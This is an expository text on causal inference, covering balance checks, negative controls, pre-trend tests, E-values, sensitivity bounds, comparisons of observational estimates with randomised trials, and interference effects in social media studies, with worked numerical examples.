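Researchers also misuse the check by asking only whether a difference is statistically significant. In the 20-person trial, seven of the ten users and three of the ten non-users were anxious. A split at least that uneven happens by chance in 18% of draws, so a significance test would not detect it, yet it added 1.6 points to the estimate of an effect whose true value was 1. It is better to look at the size of each difference and how strongly the characteristic affects the outcome.

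### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any effect that appears must come from bias. *Evidence of Bias in Estimates of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) compared death rates among older Americans who had and hadn't had a flu vaccine. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death. But in the weeks before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, their risk was already 61% lower. The vaccine can't have caused that earlier difference, which probably arose because people close to death were less likely to get vaccinated.

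A study of social media's effect on distress could compare future users with future non-users before anyone opened an account. If the future users were already more distressed, a later difference can't be entirely due to social media.

A reassuring result from a negative control is harder to interpret, because the control can detect a confounder only if the confounder affects it. Suppose a researcher finds that social media use has no association with teenagers' height. Anxiety doesn't affect height, so this result is no evidence that the main comparison is free of bias from anxiety. A good negative control shares as many causes as possible with the real outcome, other than the treatment.

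Qiu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations for the Integration of Clinical Trials and Real-World Data*, suggest using negative controls for another problem. When researchers add ordinary medical records to a trial, the data may not match, because trials and hospitals often define treatments and record outcomes differently. An apparent effect on an outcome that the drug can't influence may reveal the mismatch.

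### Checking trends before the treatment

Studies that assume parallel trends usually include a graph of how the two groups changed before the treatment. If none of the earlier differences is statistically significant, researchers typically treat the assumption as supported.

Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how well this check works. He found 70 papers with such graphs in three leading economics journals between 2014 and 2018, and 12 had the data he needed. For each of the 12, he calculated how fast the groups would have to drift apart at a steady rate for the check to detect it half the time, and how much bias that drift would cause. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

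In the simplest case, with one survey before the baseline and one after it, a steady drift moves the groups apart by the same amount in both periods. If the two comparisons are equally precise, a drift that the check detects only half the time will also produce a false "significant" effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports somewhat better odds of detection in one set of simulations, where the check caught a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 63% of the time with a sample of 1,000.

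Passing the check can also make the bias worse. Suppose fast internet has no effect, but the gap in distress between two groups of towns grows by half a point a year.

| | Year before | Baseline year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gap recorded in the surveys | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

By chance, the baseline survey records too small a gap, so the earlier change is only 0.1, which looks like no trend, and the later change is 0.9, which looks like a large effect. With an accurate baseline, both changes would have been 0.5, making the drift easier to see and the false effect smaller. Studies that pass the check for an earlier trend therefore tend to be those with the most misleading baselines. In Roth's simulations, passing the check more than doubled the bias in one estimate of the first-period effect and increased it in most of the others.

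Roth's calculations assume a steady drift and cover only published papers, where weak checks may be unusually common. His results don't mean that researchers should stop looking at earlier trends. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, consider how the check affects a whole collection of studies. Suppose 50 of 100 studies have diverging trends and the check detects half of them. It removes 25 flawed studies and, by mistake, two or three sound ones. The share of flawed studies falls from 50% to 34%. Average bias also falls, unless the flawed studies that pass are more than about 45% more biased than flawed studies in general. In a simulation modelled on American divorce laws, the check did reduce bias. It would do little good in a field where almost every study was flawed, because there would be hardly any sound studies to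 keep.

Another approach puts the burden of proof on the researcher. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) describes tests that a study passes only if the data show that any earlier difference in trends was negligibly small. An imprecise study fails these tests but would easily pass the usual check. The paper applied the tests to data from a 2004 study of policing and car theft in Buenos Aires, and concluded that differences in trends too small for the usual check to detect might explain the reported effect.

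*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) emphasises that even exactly parallel trends before a treatment don't guarantee that trends would have stayed parallel afterwards without it. In his teaching slides, Roth gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and reforms unemployment insurance at the same time. Even if employment there had closely followed employment in other states for a decade, the comparison would attribute the effect of both policies to the minimum wage.

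### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Since tests can't confirm an assumption, researchers also use sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. The method's most famous early use was in the dispute over smoking.

By the 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Nobody could run a trial that assigned people to smoke for decades. Fisher, a leading advocate of random assignment, suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Cornfield and colleagues (1959) calculated how common such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the difference in risk.

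Suppose smoking does nothing, and the factor multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have it, then

risk ratio = [1 + (r − 1)p₁] / [1 + (r − 1)p₀], which is never more than p₁/p₀.

As r increases, the 1s matter less and the ratio approaches p₁/p₀ but never exceeds it. To produce a ninefold risk, the factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it, and at 90% a factor that multiplied the risk by 100 would produce a ratio of only 8.3.

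The calculation doesn't prove that no hidden factor exists, but it turned a vague possibility into the specific and unlikely claim that one of extraordinary strength exists. The argument is far weaker for small effects. A hidden factor only 1.5 times as common among the treated could explain a risk ratio of 1.5, if it were a strong enough cause of the outcome.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a single number called the E-value. If a confounder is up to a times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to b, the largest risk ratio it can create by itself is ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the answer when a and b are equal:

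E²/(2E − 1) = RR, so E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37. A confounder that was 2.37 times as common among the treated and multiplied the risk by 2.37 could explain the whole association, but one weaker in both respects could not. For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 17.5. The same formula applies to the end of the confidence interval nearest 1. If the interval around 1.5 runs from 1.1 to 2.0, a confounder with a strength of 1.43 could move the interval to include 1, which means no effect.

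Critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, object that the E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it adds no information about whether a strong confounder exists, and researchers can report it without thinking about any particular confounder. Confounding could still explain a result with an E-value of 2.37. In the earlier example, anxious people made up three quarters of social media users and one quarter of non-users. If anxiety also tripled the risk of depression, it would by itself produce a risk ratio of (1 + 2 × ¾)/(1 + 2 × ¼) = 1.67, which is larger than the observed 1.5. Several weaker confounders can also combine to produce as much bias as a strong one.

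The E-value also does not account for any bias other than confounding. The relative risk of 0.66 for heart disease among women on hormones has an E-value of about 2.4 (for ratios below 1, the formula uses 1/RR). That association was misleading largely because of which women the studies compared, so the E-value, which measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the association, missed much of the problem. The E-value is useful if researchers compare it with the strength of known causes, but a large one is not evidence that a study is sound.

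### How different could later trends have been?

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) applies the same idea to differences in trends. The researcher assumes that the later drift was at most M times as large as the largest earlier one, instead of testing whether the earlier drift was zero.

Suppose the estimated effect after one year is 0.8, and before the treatment the two groups drifted apart by up to 0.5 per year. If the drift after treatment is at most M times as large, it lies between −0.5M and 0.5M. Subtracting it from 0.8 gives an effect between 0.8 − 0.5M and 0.8 + 0.5M.

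| Later drift compared with the worst earlier drift | Possible effects |
|---|---|
| None (M = 0) | 0.8 |
| No larger (M = 1) | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Up to twice as large (M = 2) | −0.2 to 1.8 |

The range first includes zero at M = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Readers who think the later drift could have been 1.6 times as large as the worst earlier one shouldn't conclude that the treatment had an effect.

In practice, the method also allows for chance errors in both the estimate and the earlier drift. *Mixtape-Exercises-Violations of PT*, a teaching exercise, uses data on the 2014 expansion of Medicaid. Assuming exactly parallel trends, the 95% interval for the effect in the first year is 0.026 to 0.058. It widens to 0.003 to 0.081 if the later drift can be up to 1.5 times the worst earlier one (M = 1.5), and to −0.008 to 0.092 if it can be up to twice the worst earlier one (M = 2). Only the last interval includes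 zero, so the evidence for an effect holds at M = 1.5 but not at M = 2.

This uses the earlier years better than a pass-or-fail test does, because imprecise data from those years widen the interval but make the test easier to pass. The data can't determine M, however. M = 1 might be generous if nothing else changed when the treatment began, but no modest value is safe if another law took effect in the same month.

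### Triangulation

Researchers can also compare studies that depend on different assumptions, an approach epidemiologists call triangulation. When two studies each have a 30% chance of finding a false effect because of bias, the chance that both do is 9% if their biases are unrelated, but 30% if they have the same bias. Ten surveys that failed to record anxiety would all overestimate the effect of social media, and pooling them would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

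The case against cigarettes was strong partly because the evidence came from different sources. The risk of lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, it fell among people who had quit, and tar caused tumours in laboratory animals. A gene that led people to smoke and also raised their risk of the disease might explain one of these findings but could hardly explain all three.

By this standard, the German turnout estimates support each other less than they seem to. Falck and colleagues used two instruments and estimated falls of 3.6 and 3.4 points, but both instruments depend on where the telephone exchanges were. If remoteness affected turnout in one comparison, it could have done so in the other.

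When one study probably overstates an effect and another probably understates it, the two are especially useful together because the truth probably lies between their estimates. Manski's bounds combine in a similar way. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives an example in which three clinicians' records show that a treatment's survival rate is between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three clinicians' patients would respond alike, the rate must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result because the other two already exclude more values at each end. If the patients would respond differently, the ranges can't be combined this way.

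### Questions to ask of any study

A reader who wants to judge a study can ask:

1. What effect is the study meant to find, and in whom?
2. How did people come to be treated or untreated?
3. Which assumption has the weakest support?
4. Could the reported checks have detected a failure large enough to matter?
5. How large a failure would change the conclusion?
6. Have studies with different weaknesses reached the same answer?

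DEVOTE, a trial that Qiu and colleagues use as their main example, compared two long-acting insulins, degludec and glargine, in people with diabetes. It was designed to show that degludec did not raise the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by more than 30%, and it did. Patients were randomly assigned to one of the insulins, and both they and their doctors were blinded to which one, so there is little reason to worry about confounding.

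The assumption to examine is that patients stayed on the insulin they were assigned. Switching treatments usually makes an effect harder to detect, which makes it easier for a trial meant to show that two drugs are similar to succeed. If degludec raised the risk by 40%, and patients in that arm spent 40% of the trial on glargine, the observed increase would be about 0.6 × 40% = 24%, which is within the limit. Comparing the two groups at the start of the trial could not detect this, so readers should check how many patients stopped or switched. The result also applies most directly to people at high risk, since 63% of the participants already had cardiovascular disease. Researchers could use ordinary medical records to include people at lower risk, but they would have to deal with the confounding that DEVOTE avoided.

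Abadie and colleagues reanalysed the effect of American laws that allowed one spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent. Some states adopted such laws between 1969 and 1985 and others did not. They estimated the effect on divorce rates in the states that did. The annual divorce rate rose by about 0.3 per 1,000 people in the first seven years and later fell below what it would have been without the laws.

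Parallel trends is the assumption with the weakest support, because state legislatures chose whether and when to act. Legislators might have changed the law because divorce was already becoming more common in their state. Abadie and colleagues found that differences in trends before the laws changed were close to zero, and their check was precise enough to detect differences as large as the effects in the first few years after the change. This evidence is better than what most such studies have.

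The parallel-trends assumption would not have to fail by much after the reforms to change the conclusion, though. The national divorce rate rose from about 3 per 1,000 in the late 1960s to over 5 by 1980. If the rate in the reforming states would have risen by 2.3 per 1,000 without the new laws, while it rose by 2 elsewhere, the early effect would disappear. The reforming states had higher divorce rates to begin with, so the same percentage rise everywhere would have produced a gap like this. The earlier years are only a limited guide, because divorce rose fastest in the 1970s, when many of the laws were taking effect.

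Leora Friedberg and Justin Wolfers had also compared states that changed these laws at different times, so their studies share this weakness. Court records showing how many divorces went ahead against one spouse's wishes would add more than another analysis of the same states.

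## Observational estimates tested against experiments

Negative controls and sensitivity analyses give only indirect evidence about bias. If a randomised trial has already estimated an effect, researchers can measure the bias of an observational method more directly. They keep the people who received the treatment in the trial, set aside the randomised control group, and find a comparison group some other way, as they would have to without a trial. They then check whether the observational analysis recovers the trial's result.

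observational estimate − trial estimate = bias + difference in estimands + chance error

The gap between an observational estimate and a trial estimate measures the observational study's bias only when sampling error and differences between the study populations are small. If the trial enrolled 50-year-olds and the observational data cover 75-year-olds, both estimates could be correct and still differ. If the trial was small, its own estimate may be far from the truth.

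### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde made this kind of test famous in 1986. An American programme in the 1970s had given work experience and training to people with very poor job prospects, chosen at random from those eligible. In the trial data, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, whose 1975 earnings averaged about $14,000 and $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. The standard regression methods of the time gave widely varying estimates, many of which suggested that training had greatly reduced the men's earnings.

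In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion using propensity scores. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794, and compared these men only with similar survey respondents. Their estimates came close to the trial's.

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied a range of modern estimators to the same men. With one survey as the comparison group, several estimates were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. With the other, they ranged from $4 to $2,420. They also estimated the "effect" of training on 1975 earnings, which should have been zero because training had not yet begun, but every estimator gave a large loss. Unlike the main analysis, this check did not adjust for 1975 earnings, so the result might mean only that those earnings are an important confounder.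 But the methods also failed on LaLonde's original sample of men, so Dehejia and Wahba's close match was probably partly luck.

### Advertising on Facebook

The job-training data cover a few hundred trainees and about ten characteristics. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) ran the same kind of test with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. The median experiment included 7.4 million people, so chance error was a much smaller problem.

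Whenever Facebook has space for an advert, it holds an auction among advertisers. In these experiments, it first randomly divided each campaign's target audience into a test group and a control group. People in the test group saw the campaign's advert when it won an auction. When it won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The control group therefore saw what everybody would have seen without the campaign.

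In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the advert at least once. The estimand is the average effect among the people who saw it, which researchers can work out from the trial as they would a complier effect, because nobody in the control group could see the advert. Gordon and colleagues express it as "lift":

lift = (rate of action with the advert − rate without it) / rate without it

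If 1.29% of the people who saw an advert visit the product page, and 1% would have visited anyway, the lift is 29%.

For the observational version, the researchers discarded the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen the advert with those who had not. An advertiser without an experiment could make only this comparison. The two groups differ partly because people who spend more time online see more adverts and also buy more online, and partly because Facebook's auctions favour people its software predicts will respond.

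To adjust for these differences, the researchers used each person's age, number of friends, interests, recent activity and past dealings with the advertiser, as well as Facebook's prediction of whether the person would respond. They tried two estimators. For the first, matching, they used a neural network to estimate each person's probability of seeing the advert, called the propensity score, then compared people who did and didn't see it within each of 100 bands of the score. The second, double machine learning, adds a network that predicts the outcome and combines the two networks' predictions so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate.

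| Outcome | Median lift in the trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle-stage, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late-stage, mostly purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning typically made adverts look almost five times as effective at producing purchases as they were, though its estimates for individual campaigns could also be too low. The median gap between its estimate and the trial's was 115 percentage points for early-stage outcomes and 57 points for late-stage ones.

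In about four fifths of cases, each adjustment method came closer to the trial's estimate than a plain comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the advert. But double machine learning removed at least four fifths of the error for only 20% of early-stage outcomes and 31% of late-stage ones.

### Why a better estimator could not help

Gordon and colleagues think the problem is the data, not the models. Facebook updates its predictions about each person throughout a campaign, but the researchers had only its prediction from the first auction in which the advert competed for that person. Most of their other information dated from the Sunday before the campaign began. If someone started looking for running shoes in the second week, the data would not reflect it.

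Suppose 2,000 people have identical records, and half of them have just started looking for shoes. Facebook's software detects this, but nobody stores the information. The advert has no effect on anyone.

| | Looking for shoes | Not looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advert | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Of these, bought shoes | 90 (10%) | 5 (1%) | 95 (6.8%) |
| Did not see it | 100 | 500 | 600 |
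| Of these, bought shoes | 10 (10%) | 5 (1%) | 15 (2.5%) |

The researcher sees only the last column, where a useless advert appears to have a lift of 171%. Since all 2,000 records are the same, any estimator has to give everyone the same propensity score, 70%, and the same predicted chance of buying. A more powerful neural network would estimate the 6.8% and the 2.5% more precisely, but the gap between them would remain. If the data also recorded who was looking for shoes, even a simple method would give the right answer.

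Some evidence supports this diagnosis. Tunuguntla built his own system for bidding on adverts and kept detailed records of each bid, and his observational estimate matched the result of a trial. To keep similar records, Facebook would have to store hundreds of data points per auction for probably billions of auctions a day. Gordon and colleagues doubt that any platform could justify the cost when it can run experiments instead.

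Advertising is also an unusually hard case for adjustment. The platform selects people largely by predicting the outcome the researcher wants to study, and the effects are tiny. For the median late-stage outcome, adverts caused about 2 extra people to act for every 10,000 who saw them, so a small difference between the groups can be much larger than the effect. The methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were large even for new customers.

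### Drug trials and insurance records

Observational estimates have come much closer to trials in medicine, at least under favourable conditions. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, a team led by Wang and Schneeweiss used American insurance records to emulate 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They compared people just starting one drug with people just starting another drug or a stand-in for the placebo, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. They published the plan for each emulation before looking at its results.

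Matching brought the estimate from insurance records much closer to the result of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.87. The records gave 0.57 before matching, which implied a much larger benefit, and 0.82 after it. The two groups of patients were evidently very different, but the records contained most of the information needed to adjust for those differences.

Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. A correlation can be high even if every estimate is too favourable by the same amount, so it also matters how often the insurance estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

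| | Correlation with the trials | Estimate inside the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|
| All emulations | 0.82 | 66% |
| The 16 closest to the trial's design | 0.93 | 88% |
| The other 16 | 0.53 | 50% |

Even a perfect emulation wouldn't score 100% in the last column, because both studies' estimates contain chance error. If two equally precise studies have the same true effect, each one's estimate falls inside the other's interval only about 83% of the time. If one of them is enormous, its estimate falls inside the other's interval 95% of the time. The 88% for close emulations is therefore about as good as anyone could expect, while 50% is clearly poor. One of the worst failures was the emulation of IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85, a benefit, but the insurance records gave 1.13, an apparent harm.

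An emulation counted as close if the records captured the outcome and the comparison treatment well, and if the trial had no features that ordinary care lacks. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, found that three such features accounted for most of the disagreement beyond chance:

- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record which drugs a patient receives.
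- The trial made patients stop a medicine they were already taking, so its result mixed the effect of the new drug with the effect of stopping the old one.
- The drug worked slowly, and patients in ordinary care often gave it up before it could help.

In all three cases, the trial and the analysis of records address partly different questions, so their results could differ even without confounding. This finding is tentative because Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from ten candidates using only 29 pairs of studies, and the RCT-DUPLICATE team defined a "close" emulation after seeing the results.

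A larger review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and emulations, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. On average the emulations were neither more nor less favourable than the trials, but a single emulation can still differ from its trial in either direction. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* likewise found no significant average difference from trials across 29 reviews, but considerable variation from study to study.

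The RCT-DUPLICATE team had chosen trials that looked possible to emulate, which probably explains part of its better score. Researchers who know a trial's answer may also, without meaning to, prefer analyses that reproduce it. In two cases the team produced its estimate before the trial's result was public, and both times the two agreed (0.91 against 0.98, and 1.35 against 1.28). Wang and colleagues cite a less encouraging review by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 comparisons where the observational study came out first. Those studies tended to exaggerate the benefits that later trials found. They did not set out to emulate a trial, so avoidable mistakes such as immortal time bias may account for some of the exaggeration.

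### Trials that disagree with each other

These tests treat the trial's result as correct, but trials of the same question also disagree. Heyard and colleagues point out that even "twin trials", which follow practically identical plans, can differ in their findings.

Chance and differences between the participants explain some of this. Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, add that taking part in a trial can itself affect people's health, for example through extra check-ups or advice. Suppose two trials test the same blood pressure drug, and in one of them a nurse phones every patient each week. If the calls lower blood pressure by the same amount in both arms, the difference between the arms doesn't change. If the calls mainly remind people to take their tablets, they help the drug arm more than the placebo arm, and the drug's effect will be larger in that trial. Two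 perfectly randomised trials with identical patients can therefore have different true effects. To expect the trials to agree, a researcher has to assume that the effects of taking part are absent, or the same in both trials, or at least the same in both arms of each trial.

A gap between an observational estimate and a trial estimate is therefore not always due to an error in the observational study. This argument is weak for the Facebook results, because the researchers took the test group, the adverts and the outcomes from the same experiments that produced the trial estimates.

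### The illusion of learning

Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2009), in *The illusion of learning from observational research*, worked out how much weight to give a large observational study when combining it with a small trial of the same effect. The weight depends on how much we know about the observational study's bias.

The usual way to combine two estimates is to give each a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). An observational estimate is uncertain for two reasons, chance and bias, so we have to add the two variances. Its share of the total weight is then

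weight = σₑ² / (σₑ² + σₒ² + σ_b²),

where σₑ is the trial's standard error, σₒ is the observational study's standard error, and σ_b is the standard deviation of our beliefs about the bias, which we take to be zero on average. If σ_b is 4, for example, we think the bias is probably somewhere between −8 and 8.

Suppose a trial estimates an effect of 1 with a standard error of 2, and an observational study estimates an effect of 5 with a standard error of 0.5.

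| Standard deviation of the bias | Weight on the observational study | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certainly no bias) | 4 / 4.25 = 94% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 4 / 5.25 = 76% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4 / 20.25 = 20% | 1.8 |
| Unlimited (nothing known) | 0% | 1.0 |

In the last row, we learn nothing from the observational study, although its standard error is a quarter of the trial's. This is the illusion that the paper's title refers to. Making the observational study larger hardly helps. In the third row, making it infinitely large would raise its weight only from 19.8% to 20%.

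Many people took this as an argument for doing only experiments. Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, recalls that reaction in a room full of political scientists, and suspects that more people have cited the essay than read it. The mathematics is correct, but it shows that observational studies are worthless only if researchers know nothing at all about the bias. They would have to think a bias of a million as plausible as a bias of 1, and they nearly always know more than that.

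The political scientist Christopher Achen makes a different objection in *RCTs versus Observational Research*. The model treats the trial as an unbiased guide to the population we care about, but an experiment that encourages people to vote in a Republican primary in Michigan may be a poor guide to how Democrats would respond in a general election in Louisiana. If we are unsure how well the trial's result carries over, we should add that uncertainty to the trial's variance. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3, the observational study's weight in the third row of the table becomes (4 + 9) / (4 + 9 + 0.25 + 16) = 44%, more than double the original. If we knew nothing about how the trial carried over but were sure that the observational study was unbiased, the trial would get no weight.

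Achen is right that the original model leaves out the main weakness of trials. His correction matters most when the observational study covers the population of interest and the trial doesn't. If both studies took place in Michigan, the problem of applying their results to Louisiana would affect both.

### Learning the bias from calibration studies

If the weight depends on how much we know about the bias, the obvious response is to learn more about it. Donald Green, one of the three people who described the illusion, has since worked on this with Wu, Salazar and others. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) first shows why collecting more observational studies of the same effect is not enough. Suppose many such studies give an average estimate of 6. The effect could be 6 with no average bias, or 1 with an average bias of 5, and the studies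 would give the same results in both cases. Researchers who estimate the average bias from these studies get exactly the trial's estimate, but with an unjustifiably narrower margin of error.

Their solution is to run a set of negative controls, which they call calibration studies, and use the results to estimate the average bias and how much it varies. For example, researchers who study whether phone calls persuade people to vote often compare people who answered the call with similar people who weren't called. People who answer the phone may be more likely to vote anyway. To measure this bias, researchers can call a random group about something unrelated to the election and run the same comparison on those who answer, treating any apparent effect on voting as bias.

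Medical researchers have found bias in a similar way. In a trial of hormone therapy, women who took their hormones faithfully were less likely to die than women who didn't. But the same was true of women who faithfully took the placebo, so the difference came from the sort of women who take their tablets rather than from the hormones.

Once researchers have estimated the bias, they subtract its average from the observational estimate and use its spread to set that estimate's weight. Suppose calibration studies show that the bias in the earlier example averages 3, with a standard deviation of 1. The observational estimate of 5 becomes 2, its weight is 76%, and the combined estimate is 0.76 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 = 1.8. Without the calibration studies, a researcher who assumed that the bias averaged zero would have reported 4.0.

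Wu and colleagues tried the method on a real experiment near Atlanta, in which households received letters comparing their water use with other people's. They divided the data into 100 parts and kept one as a small trial. They created artificial confounding in the other 99 by making heavy water users more likely to have received the letter. They also built a calibration study from each of the 99, using a fake treatment with the same confounding and no effect.

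| | Estimated effect on water use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Small trial alone | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| Small trial plus observational studies, no calibration | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| Small trial plus observational studies, with calibration | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

The interval in the third row excludes the result of the full experiment, an example of the false confidence that Wu and colleagues warn about. Calibration gave nearly the right answer and was about as precise as the full experiment.

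The method depends on the assumption that the biases in the calibration studies and the studies of interest come from the same population. This was true in the water example because the researchers had created both biases with the same formula. Nobody can confirm it in ordinary use, since that would require knowing the bias in the study of interest. The assumption is another form of exchangeability, between studies instead of people.

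The Facebook experiments suggest how the assumption could fail. They are a very large calibration exercise, in which the trial results show the bias of each observational estimate. An advertiser could subtract the average bias from a new campaign's estimate. But the observational methods made larger errors for campaigns aimed at existing customers than for those aimed at new ones, so a correction based on one kind of campaign would be wrong for the other.

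Even with the right kind of campaign, the bias may vary too much for calibration to be useful. Among early-stage outcomes for which the trials found a lift of about 19%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from 39% to 205%. If the biases followed a bell curve, that spread would imply a standard deviation of about 120 percentage points. When combined with a trial whose standard error is 5 points, the corrected observational estimate should get a weight of about 0.2%.

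## Effects on one person and effects on a whole society

The Facebook advertising trials were a good standard for judging other methods partly because one person seeing an advert for shoes has little effect on what her friends buy. Social media use is different, because a teenager's account is useful only because her friends have accounts too, and what they post affects her as well as them. A trial that asks her to give up social media, however well run, measures the effect of one person stopping while her friends carry on, which is not the same as the effect of social media on a whole generation.

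### When other people's treatment matters

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran a trial on 61 million users. Some saw a message encouraging them to vote, with photos of friends who said they had already voted. The researchers estimated that this message produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it. Because Facebook chose at random who saw the message, they could also look for an effect on those people's friends. National Geographic's *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook* reports that the message led close friends to cast another 282,000 votes but had no effect on ordinary friends. More than four fifths of the extra votes therefore came from close friends.

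The no-interference assumption rules out effects of one person's treatment on another person's outcome. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (2026) calls the usual average treatment effect "no longer well-defined" when people in a group affect one another, so a researcher has to specify what everyone else is doing.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines Zᵢ as 1 if researchers encourage person i to quit social media and 0 if they don't, and Z₋ᵢ as everybody else's assignments.

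- The small-scale effect is the average of Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 1, Z₋ᵢ = 0) − Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 0, Z₋ᵢ = 0). One person quits and nobody else does.
- The population-wide effect is the average of Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 1, Z₋ᵢ = 1) − Yᵢ(Zᵢ = 0, Z₋ᵢ = 0). Everybody quits.

Felton calls these the local-intervention and global-intervention effects. Both start from a world in which nobody quits, and they differ only in how many people then quit. If there is no interference, Z₋ᵢ does not affect person i's outcome, so the two effects are equal.

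### Two worked cases

In a hypothetical school, each student's distress depends on her own use of social media (1 if she uses it, 0 if not) and on the share of her peers who use it. In the first case,

distress = 2 + own use + 3 × share of peers who use it.

In the second case, using social media makes a student feel better, because it keeps her in touch with her friends, but her peers' use still harms her:

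distress = 2 − own use + 3 × share of peers who use it.

| | Nobody uses it | Everyone uses it except her | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her distress in the first case | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Her distress in the second case | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In the first case, a student who quits social media while everyone else stays on it has her distress fall from 6 to 5, so a trial would find that social media adds 1 point of distress. Mass adoption raised her distress by 4 points, from 2 to 6.

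In the second case, mass adoption of social media raised every student's distress from 2 to 4, but a student who quits alone goes from 4 to 5. A trial would correctly find that quitting raises distress by 1, and a reader might wrongly conclude that social media is good for teenagers. Each student is better off using it as long as the others do, though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Felton cites experimental evidence that such collective traps exist on real platforms.

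The total effect of mass adoption has two parts. With Y(own use, peers' use) for a student's distress,

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of a student's own use when everyone around her uses social media. A trial in which students quit individually measures this effect. The second bracket is the effect of other people's use on somebody who abstains. It is 3 in both cases, and the trial provides no information about it. The two effects add up to 1 + 3 = 4 in the first case and −1 + 3 = 2 in the second.

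Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could harm an abstainer, whom he calls Alice. Her friends may show her posts on their own phones. If social media makes them anxious, their anxiety may spread to her. They may arrange everything online, so she misses out, or have less time to meet in person. Institutions may change too. If news outlets publish more bad news because people share it more, Alice reads it even without an account. He compares her to the only person who quits smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers, though he isn't suggesting that social media is as harmful as smoking.

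### What ordinary studies estimate when people affect each other

Recruiting more people from the same school would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers draw half of the students at random to quit, and the first formula holds. Half of each student's peers now use social media, so quitters score 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the others score 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5. The difference is still 1. Everyone scored 6 before the trial, so the controls have improved by 1.5 points without changing their habits. The comparison between the arms misses this improvement because it happened in both.

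*Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) calls what a trial like this estimates the "expected average treatment effect", which is the effect of changing one person's treatment, averaged over the assignments that chance could have given everyone else. The usual methods still estimate it correctly if interference is limited, meaning that each person affects only a few others. Felton counts it as a small-scale effect.

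Felton thinks critics are imprecise when they object, as they sometimes do, that social media trials violate the no-interference assumption. If a trial recruits one student from each of 100 distant schools, no participant affects any other, so the assumption holds within the trial and the estimate can be unbiased. The students' friends, who are not in the trial, still affect them. The estimate is valid for the small-scale question, but it is a mistake to apply it to the population-wide one.

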